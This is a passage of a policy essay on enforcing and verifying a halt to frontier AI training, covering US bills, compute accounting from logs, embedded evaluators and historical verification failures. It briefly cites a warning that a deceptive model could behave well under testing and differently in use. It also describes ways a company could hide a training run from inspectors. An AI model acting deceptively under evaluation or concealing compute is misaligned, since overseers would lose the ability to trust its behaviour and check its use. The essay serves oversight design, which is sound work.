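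Anthropic's rival draft became public in October 2026. It has nearly the same threshold of harm, but would let the government block only a model's release or use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes the decision as one for a judge in Washington, DC. The two proposals also differ on proof:

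| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What the order can stop | Development, deployment or internal use | Release or use |
| Proof required | A preliminary determination for the first 45 days, then a written finding with its factual basis | A detailed case, made to the court, that the risk is imminent |
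| Role of the court | Reviews the final order and can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question afresh, without deference to the department or the evaluators |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register, but need no licence |

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill would make it very hard to block a dangerous model. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim considers the provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording that overrides state laws.

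A training halt has to take effect before the training is finished, so the FRONTIER Act's approach is better than involving a judge early. Under the Act, the order applies at once and the company can challenge it afterwards, first at a hearing within the department, where the Secretary must justify the order, and then in court once the order is final. There is still a case for involving a judge early, because the June letter showed how suddenly one department can cut off a product, and a Secretary could use the same power against a company that had annoyed the president.

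The FRONTIER Act would not provide a complete training halt. An order has to name a model. It would automatically cover modified versions of that model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but the Secretary would have to separately name any new model trained from scratch on other data. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company could argue that a model still in training and below that threshold isn't a frontier model yet. A law meant to stop training should let the Secretary restrict all of a developer's runs above a given size.

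The halt would also end after at most 135 days, 45 under a provisional order and 90 under a final one, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding that the danger remained. The section on emergency orders gives the Commerce Department no right to enter data centres or read computing logs to check whether the company is obeying.

Other bills deal mainly with models that already exist. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down a dangerous system, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). It would also make companies preserve model weights and operating records after certain incidents, which could help an investigator reconstruct a forbidden training run. A Senate bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence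 Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would bar companies from deploying models above 10²⁶ operations unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme.

None of these bills is law. The FRONTIER Act was referred to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*), and one of its sponsors pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

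### Punishing lies and breaches

Under US law, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if they weren't under oath. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years. These laws would apply to a training halt without new AI legislation, provided the lie or the records concern a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. They might not cover a false statement to a private auditor, so a regulator should have named executives sign the company's declaration and send it directly to the agency.

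Fines for breaking AI rules vary greatly. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The US company's 100,000 chips cost about $4.8 million a day to run, at a rough price of $2 an hour each, so the penalty equals about five hours of that cost. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under Article 101 of the EU act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That could be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The Commission can impose these fines for breaching the main rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. In China, Didi's review ended in 2022 with a fine of about $1.2 billion.

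The FRONTIER Act would allow civil penalties of up to $10 million for each day that a company broke an emergency order. A forbidden 29-day training run could cost $290 million in penalties, on top of about $139 million in computing. A company that expected to win the race to automated research might still pay. The bill's prison term of up to ten years for willful violations would probably do more than the fines to deter the people who would authorize the run.

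### Where the powers run out

Some of the US company's rented chips are in other countries. A US agency can demand records that the company controls, wherever they are stored, and can put pressure on executives who live in the United States. It cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host country's permission, and a foreign cloud provider with no US business can ignore its demands. Foreign engineers working abroad may also be hard to question. The FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knowingly helped the company to break an order, but a US court would still need jurisdiction over that person or business.

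Military work is often outside the regulator's authority. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the Commerce Secretary could not use an emergency order against a lawful Pentagon training project. A contractor training a model for the Pentagon might claim the same protection. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

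A government may also choose not to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an order, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The FTC also has ties to the White House. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, attended the December meeting on the Accord as a vice chair of the president's AI task force, according to Stan.

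State officials can enforce some rules even if the federal government is unwilling to act. For example, California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own safety framework. But the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in this area, and its sponsors' summary lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws it targets. State attorneys general could still enforce the bill's reporting and audit rules, but only the US attorney general could go to court to enforce an emergency order.

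## Checking a halt inside one company

Suppose Congress has passed the missing laws and a regulator orders the US company to stop training tonight. No government has given such an order, so nobody has a tested procedure for checking one. The company already collects most of the evidence, because its engineers need to know which chips are busy, which have failed and how much each team's work costs. The regulator would preserve these records, settle the list of the company's clusters (groups of accelerators wired together to share a job), revoke permission to launch training jobs, collect the logs, check them against each other and interview staff. It would repeat the check for as long as the halt lasts.

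### The first day

The regulator secures the records first because many companies delete old logs automatically after a few weeks. It orders the company to stop the deletion and copies the logs to storage that the company can't alter. It also records a hash of each model, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file does. If the company is serving a model in May whose hash matches none of those recorded in March, someone has altered a model or made a new one. The reason may be innocent, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, but the company has to give it. The copies expose later tampering, but not logs that were falsified before the order arrived or work that the company never logged.

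The regulator establishes the list of clusters by comparing the engineers' inventory with purchase invoices, cloud contracts and electricity bills, then visiting the buildings and checking a random sample of serial numbers. Different departments keep these documents for different reasons, so it is hard to remove a cluster from all of them. For instance, the finance department records the cost of chips to deduct it from taxable profit, so a cluster missing from the inventory would probably still be in its accounts. This check would miss chips that an executive had bought or rented through another company.

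Engineers start jobs through a scheduler, software that assigns work to chips. When they stop a training run, they can save the half-trained model. The regulator should let them do so and then lock the copy away. The company then loses time but keeps the work it has paid for, so it has less reason to resist the order. The company also removes training permission from every account, including those of AI agents that start jobs for engineers.

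Revoking permission stops employees who would have kept training out of habit or because nobody told them about the order. It is much less effective against a determined company, because the administrators who removed the permission can restore it or run a program on the chips without using the scheduler. The regulator could require its own approval for any change to permissions, but a job permitted to run inference might still contain training code, so the regulator also needs to examine what the chips ran.

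### What the logs can show

The scheduler's log lists who started each job, on which chips and for how long. Power logs provide a check on it because an H100 accelerator draws up to 700 watts under heavy load and much less when idle. If the scheduler's log shows 4,000 chips idle all night and the power log shows them drawing close to their maximum power, one of the two logs is wrong.

Network logs help distinguish training from inference. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to combine their results every few seconds. Chips that answer customers' questions work in small groups that have little reason to exchange data with each other. Heavy, regular traffic across a whole cluster therefore suggests training. This pattern is weaker when a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because most of the chips are running inference to produce those attempts. In that case, an investigator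 would look for a smaller group of chips that repeatedly sends an updated model to the rest.

The wording of the halt affects how hard these logs are to interpret. In its August 2026 proposals, the AI Futures Project suggested enforcing a temporary pause by making companies devote all their computing power to inference for outside customers. An auditor would then have to confirm only that one use, without deciding whether a particular training run was harmless. The rule would also stop the US company from using its newest model for its own AI research.

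In practice, no company could keep all its chips busy all the time. Customers ask fewer questions at night, chips break, and engineers have to test repairs. The regulator would have to allow some idle time, and the company could use the idle chips for a secret training run. To reduce this risk, the regulator could make the company switch off chips it doesn't expect to use, or rent them to someone else. The regulator would also have to check that the customers are real, because the company could set up a firm that buys its inference and uses it for AI research.

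The AI Futures Project regards the full pause as a stopgap. One of its longer-term options would reserve set shares of computing power, for example at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Outside auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the shares. They wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. This is a clever way to avoid a difficult judgement, but the option is not a halt, because the remaining 5% of the US company's own 100,000 accelerators could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 months.

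The group believes that the US government could require companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation. This is technically reasonable for a full pause, since the logs exist, but it is legally optimistic, given the gaps in what US agencies can order and inspect.

### How much training a small gap can hide

Once it has the logs, the regulator can do the compute accounting and ask the company about any accelerator hours without a confirmed use.

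Suppose the US company rents 100,000 accelerators in addition to its own 100,000. In 30 days they provide 144 million accelerator hours, and the company can't explain 2% of them. This is equivalent to 4,000 accelerators running all month. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that, which is typical of a large training run, the unexplained hours could have produced:

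4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Whether that matters depends on where the halt sets its limit.

| Limit on a training run | Time to reach it with 2% of the hours | Share of hours needed to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 days | 0.5% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 72 days | 5% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 2 years | 48% |

For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, accounts with a 2% gap are good enough for a monthly check. For 10²⁵, they would be adequate if checked monthly but not quarterly. For 10²⁴, they would be nearly useless, because the company could finish four such runs before the inspector checked the accounts. Runs this small still matter, since by a standard rule of thumb the Chinese company DeepSeek used a little over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main training of its V3 model in 2024. The US company could also use the hidden operations to improve its newest model, which would probably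 be more valuable than training a small one from scratch.

A regulator should keep a running total of unexplained hours. If it ignored any gap below 1% and reset the total each month, the company could accumulate 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months without exceeding the allowance.

Some of the gap will have an ordinary explanation. Power logs can show that some chips were idle, and repair records can show that others were broken. It would be more worrying if the same clusters had unexplained hours every night while drawing as much power as chips at full load.

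A careful cheat would label the training hours as inference, leaving no gap. To catch this, the regulator has to test some of the hours that the company has explained. It can pick a random hour on a random chip, rerun the recorded questions on the model that supposedly answered them, and compare the answers. If 2% of the hours have false labels, a random sample of 150 hours has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The regulator must still recognise the false hour, which is harder if the company has prepared convincing fake questions and answers. The sample is also of little use if the company knows in advance which hours the regulator will choose.

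### Interviews and repeat checks

Staff can explain what the logs don't show, such as why a cluster has an odd name or who asked for a job to run at three in the morning. The regulator should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers. Technicians, scheduler engineers and the staff who pay the cloud bills may be more useful than executives, because they know what normally happens and have less practice at describing it favorably.

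Large training runs break down so often that someone must be on call at all hours to restart them. An investigator can ask who was on call last month and what they were called about, then check the answers against repair tickets. A small group that fully automated its run could avoid leaving this evidence. Interviews also fail when the people who know are loyal to the company or afraid of it, so whistleblower protection matters.

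The regulator then has to repeat the check, because the list of clusters goes out of date with each delivery of chips, and an engineer who had nothing to report in March may have something to report by May. The regulator can collect logs continuously and have software look for discrepancies, but inspectors still need to visit without warning. If they came on a fixed schedule, the company could train between visits and hide the evidence before the next one.

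### The evaluators already inside AI companies

A regulator could check a halt with its own staff or rely on embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed in September. The main example of such evaluators so far is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has been working inside Anthropic.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October 2026 that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company equipment and desks, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

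This is an improvement on METR's earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could have blocked publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first major study under the closer arrangement, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including data on the computing power used in training. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

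The study shows that outsiders can see the kind of information that compute accounting needs, but they cannot always publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could still publish their main conclusions and describe what was missing. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. White accepted in the letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

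The same problem would be worse in a training halt. Anthropic includes compute and training information among its examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and a compute account consists almost entirely of such information. Under the present terms, METR could probably announce that the accounts balanced, but not show them to anyone. The order for a halt should therefore require that the regulator receive the complete accounts, regardless of what is made public.

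A halt would in one way be easier to check than the questions METR usually studies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. An outsider could do this for a claim like "No cluster ran a training job in March." Checking it would require people who understand schedulers and power meters, but no agreed theory of how an AI system might escape human control.

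### The case for embedding, and its limits

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outside testers need much deeper access than they normally get. Models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well in the test and differently once in use. Evaluators who can also examine the inside of the model have evidence beyond its answers. Apollo Research adds that an outsider can study sensitive training records and report only the conclusion, which makes a company's claim more credible without revealing its secrets. Outside groups can also spread the cost of rare expertise over several developers, but only if most developers give them access.

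Apollo developed these arguments for judging models, but with some changes they also apply to verifying a halt. An evaluator who sits with the engineers would hear about a new cluster sooner than one who visits quarterly, and would learn what the logs normally show overnight. Apollo's suggestion to report only the conclusion is more doubtful, because it works only if the audience already trusts the evaluator.

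OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors show how much the terms matter. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

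That last rule would seriously hinder an evaluator checking a halt. If an engineer told Apollo about a secret run, Apollo would have to find other proof or ask the company to confirm its own breach. METR's first assessment at OpenAI has a different limit, because it concentrates on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. An evaluator checking a halt would have to look for runs that nobody had mentioned.

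SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the whole approach in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), objecting that METR can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there. Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It also works from a research center that hosts some of those companies' employees. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. That money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

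Gyges published this criticism in September, before the October terms came out. Those terms answer part of it, since METR can publish without permission, and METR did report the extent of the redactions. The funding trail is suggestive at most, and Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the RAND money for METR. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw access is much stronger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies affected the exercise's design and how hard METR contested redactions. If METR felt that pressure in a voluntary study, it would feel more when a finding could cost a company billions of dollars.

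Size is a more practical problem. Six capable people with good software could probably reconcile one company's logs, but they would need a regulator's help to also count chips in a dozen buildings, interview the night staff and be ready for surprise visits.

### Examiners whom a company cannot dismiss

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank examiners who work inside the institutions they oversee. The comparison is fair as to where people work. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. By law, they can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

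The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations at least two resident safety inspectors at each operating US nuclear power plant. It normally moves them after seven years so that they don't become too attached to the plant. The plant has to give them an office and immediate access, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A regulator checking a training halt could copy the rule against warnings almost word for word, but at an AI company it would also have to cover electronic warnings, such as an alert to administrators whenever an inspector opens a log.

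Resident examiners still miss problems. Employees of the bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. The Comptroller's own 2017 review found that its examiners knew of about 700 related complaints by early 2010 but did not follow them up properly. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate a large hole in the reactor's steel lid over several years while resident inspectors worked at the site. Workers found the hole during repairs in March 2002. In both cases the inspectors had the access they needed but did not pursue the warning signs hard enough. A team checking a halt would risk the same failure after a few months of finding that the company's accounts balanced, so the regulator should occasionally send a second team that has not seen the first team's conclusions.

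### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence of how auditors' incentives affect their findings. Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and followed them for two years. The 240 in the control group kept the usual system.

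For the other 233 factories, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements without telling the auditors which ones they would check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The same auditors often worked in both groups, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of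 the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurement together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. AI companies get far more public attention than a dye factory in Gujarat, which may make their auditors more careful. But much more money is at stake, and the auditors would be just as tempted to please a client who might hire them again.

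The White House Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. For a training halt, the regulator should choose the evaluators and pay them from a fund that all frontier developers pay into. Company money need not be a problem if it goes through such a fund. Banks and nuclear plants pay most of the cost of their supervision through fees to the agencies, but they don't choose the inspectors. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because very few groups can do the work and several already have relationships with the companies. The regulator could more easily copy Gujarat's repeat measurements. Each month, a second team could redo the compute accounts for a few days, chosen at random after the first team had submitted its figures.

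### Volkswagen and Boeing

Even an honest examiner can fail if the company knows how the test works. US regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, following a standard pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test from signs such as speed, length of drive and steering wheel position. The software then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

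The official tests missed this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, wanted to show that diesel cars could be clean in ordinary use, and hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. The results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen had exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator found emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

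A company under a training halt could do something similar by keeping the logs clean on the clusters that inspectors usually check. The regulator therefore needs some evidence that the company doesn't produce, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings, and it should vary what it asks for. It also needs to work faster, because the US company could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in one month, whereas sixteen months passed between the publication of the road tests and Volkswagen's admission.

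The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing do much of the checking of its own aircraft. Certain Boeing employees could approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf, while Boeing continued to pay and manage them. About 1,500 Boeing staff worked in this system, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with these duties, 39% reported seeing undue pressure.

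Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the company recognised could be catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result and did not tell the agency. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not learn of it.

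The problem became known because two planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators used the flight recorders to trace the role of MCAS, and journalists and Congress then uncovered how the FAA had approved it. A secret training run might produce no such public event, at least until the company had a more capable model.

A regulator checking a training halt has to delegate some of the work, because the company's engineers know its systems best and no regulator could write every database query itself. The engineers can prepare the accounts, as long as people outside the company choose what to test and take the raw data directly from the machines. The internal safety monitoring teams that six companies have promised to set up under the Accord would be useful to a regulator for this work. But team members will depend on their companies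 for salaries and promotions, as Boeing's representatives did, so the regulator should not let them certify that training has stopped.

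## How far a state's reports about its own companies can be relied on

A US regulator that had read a company's logs and interviewed its staff could tell Washington with some confidence whether training had stopped. China would not see the logs or meet the engineers, so by default it would have to rely on national self-reporting, a state's own account of what is happening on its territory.

States have reported on themselves for decades under treaties on weapons and on gases that damage the ozone layer. They have mostly been honest when outsiders could take measurements that would expose a lie and when telling the truth did them little harm. Several governments with secret weapons programmes lied for years, even with inspectors in the country.

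### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and reported no significant diversion of material, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). Elsewhere, Iraq was building plants to enrich uranium and a factory for nuclear weapons. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

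After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to declare all its banned weapons and materials. Its first declaration, on 19 April 1991, listed no banned nuclear material. Eight days later, Iraq added what the IAEA already knew about and a research programme it called peaceful, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

*An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, two successive leaders of the IAEA's inspection team, describes what happened next. Other states gave the team information from overhead images, which led it to an army barracks where Iraq was hiding enrichment equipment. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, then admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium, but still denied that it wanted a bomb. In September the team made a surprise visit to a building in Baghdad and found trunks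 full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the papers by force and returned them early the next morning with some missing. But inspectors had hidden a few documents on themselves, including one that identified Iraq's nuclear weapons factory.

Even then, Iraq called the work theoretical research. It admitted in August 1995 that it had set out to build nuclear weapons, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Inspectors had needed foreign intelligence, surprise searches and his defection to learn the truth about a programme that had begun about ten years before the war.

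The IAEA caught North Korea much faster because North Korea declared something a laboratory could test. In May 1992 it showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. Officials said they had extracted all of it in 1990, in a single round of reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel to separate the plutonium (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*).

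Reprocessing also leaves radioactive waste. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have matching compositions, and the products of radioactive decay show roughly when the two were separated. The North Korean samples did not match each other or the country's account of the fuel, and the analysis indicated that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to appear in July, two months after the declaration.

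The IAEA could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and a bomb takes several kilograms. Two apparent waste stores probably held the answer. North Korea had left them off its list and disguised them with trees, but US satellites had photographed them. North Korea allowed a brief visit to part of one building, then refused further access, saying the sites were military. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach. A 1994 deal with the United States would have made inspectors wait at least five more years to see the stores, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

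### The Soviet Union and Syria

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. From 1987 the Soviet Union also sent other members annual declarations about its laboratories, none of which revealed the programme.

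Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was in October 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit to the programme until 1992. Outside scientists could then study the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials had blamed on contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) plotted where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. The evidence against the official explanation had existed since 1979, but foreigners couldn't get to it.

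Syria came under international inspection when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025). Foreign ships removed the declared chemicals in 2014, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the convention, confirmed the destruction of every declared production facility.

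By April 2014 several states doubted that Syria had declared its entire chemical weapons programme, and the OPCW set up a team to investigate (OPCW, 2023). The team raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven of them by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). It knew that the declaration had gaps, but it could not show what was missing while the government that wrote it controlled the sites.

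That government fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors in. In May 2026, more than 12 years after the original declaration, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. A UN official told the Security Council that some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta (United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). More than 100 locations beyond the 26 that Syria has declared may have been involved in the programme.

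A government that wants to be honest can still fail to give a full account. In August 2025, weapons experts from Syria's former government told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The area was too unsafe to visit at the time, and the OPCW advised the new authorities to guard the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that they had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in pieces at a scrapyard (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

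### Illegal gas in China

A state's report can also be false because companies have deceived the state. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, because it damages the ozone layer. Governments report their countries' production each year, and the figures for CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006.

CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world. Each year, the total in the atmosphere changes by the amount emitted minus the amount sunlight destroys. Scientists know the rate of destruction fairly well, so they can calculate global emissions from a small number of monitoring stations without asking any government. Montzka and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration had been falling only half as fast since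 2012 as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Old foam and refrigerators also leak CFC-11, but probably not enough to explain the rise, so they suspected new production.

To find the source, Rigby and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan, where the concentration of CFC-11 jumps when the wind blows from a polluting area. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* traced about 7,000 tonnes of the yearly increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They couldn't locate the remainder because much of the rest of the world was out of range of such stations. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had asked Chinese foam manufacturers directly, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using the gas.

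Nobody has shown that the central government in Beijing knew about this production when it reported that there was none. The government stepped up inspections and prosecuted some offenders. Measurements from the same stations then showed that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019, as Park and colleagues reported in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). Other governments could therefore confirm the improvement without relying on China's reports. More than five years passed between the start of the rise and the publication of evidence for it, but emissions fell only about a year later.

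### South Africa and the ozone treaty

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, which included hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. It did not say that much of this uranium had come out of bombs, and the treaty did not require it to. The inspectors had to find out whether the country had produced more uranium than it had listed.

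Inspectors could reconstruct the enrichment plant's output because its operators had kept 15 years of records, contrary to their own rules. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews by the US government laboratory PNNL, inspectors recall doing this with hand calculators. They also sent samples of the records' paper to the FBI and other agencies, which confirmed that the records were as old as they appeared.

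The IAEA's inspectors at first found a discrepancy between the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared and the amount its plant could have made. The discrepancy shrank when they went back to the records for particular periods of operation and shutdown. In September 1993, after more than 150 inspections, the IAEA concluded that the two amounts were consistent (IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa*, 1993). South Africa had promised access at any time to any place, and it let inspectors into every site they asked to see.

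South Africa's president disclosed the country's nuclear bombs in March 1993, 18 months after it agreed to inspections. One of the inspectors later said they would have had to raise the subject if the president had not, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. Some questions remained open because officials had already destroyed most of the weapons documents and had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the programme. The IAEA based its confidence mainly on the highly enriched uranium, without which South Africa could not have built more bombs of this kind.

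South Africa had been less honest about weapons in the 1980s. It developed biological weapons then, although in 1975 it had ratified the convention banning them. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect South Africa's laboratories.

Reporting under the Montreal Protocol has generally been good, except on CFC-11. Nearly all of the treaty's 198 members submit yearly figures, and atmospheric concentrations of most banned gases have fallen roughly as those figures implied. Members have also reported their own failures in advance. In 1995 Russia told the others that it and four neighbouring countries would probably miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. Donor countries later helped pay to close Russia's CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

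### What made the difference

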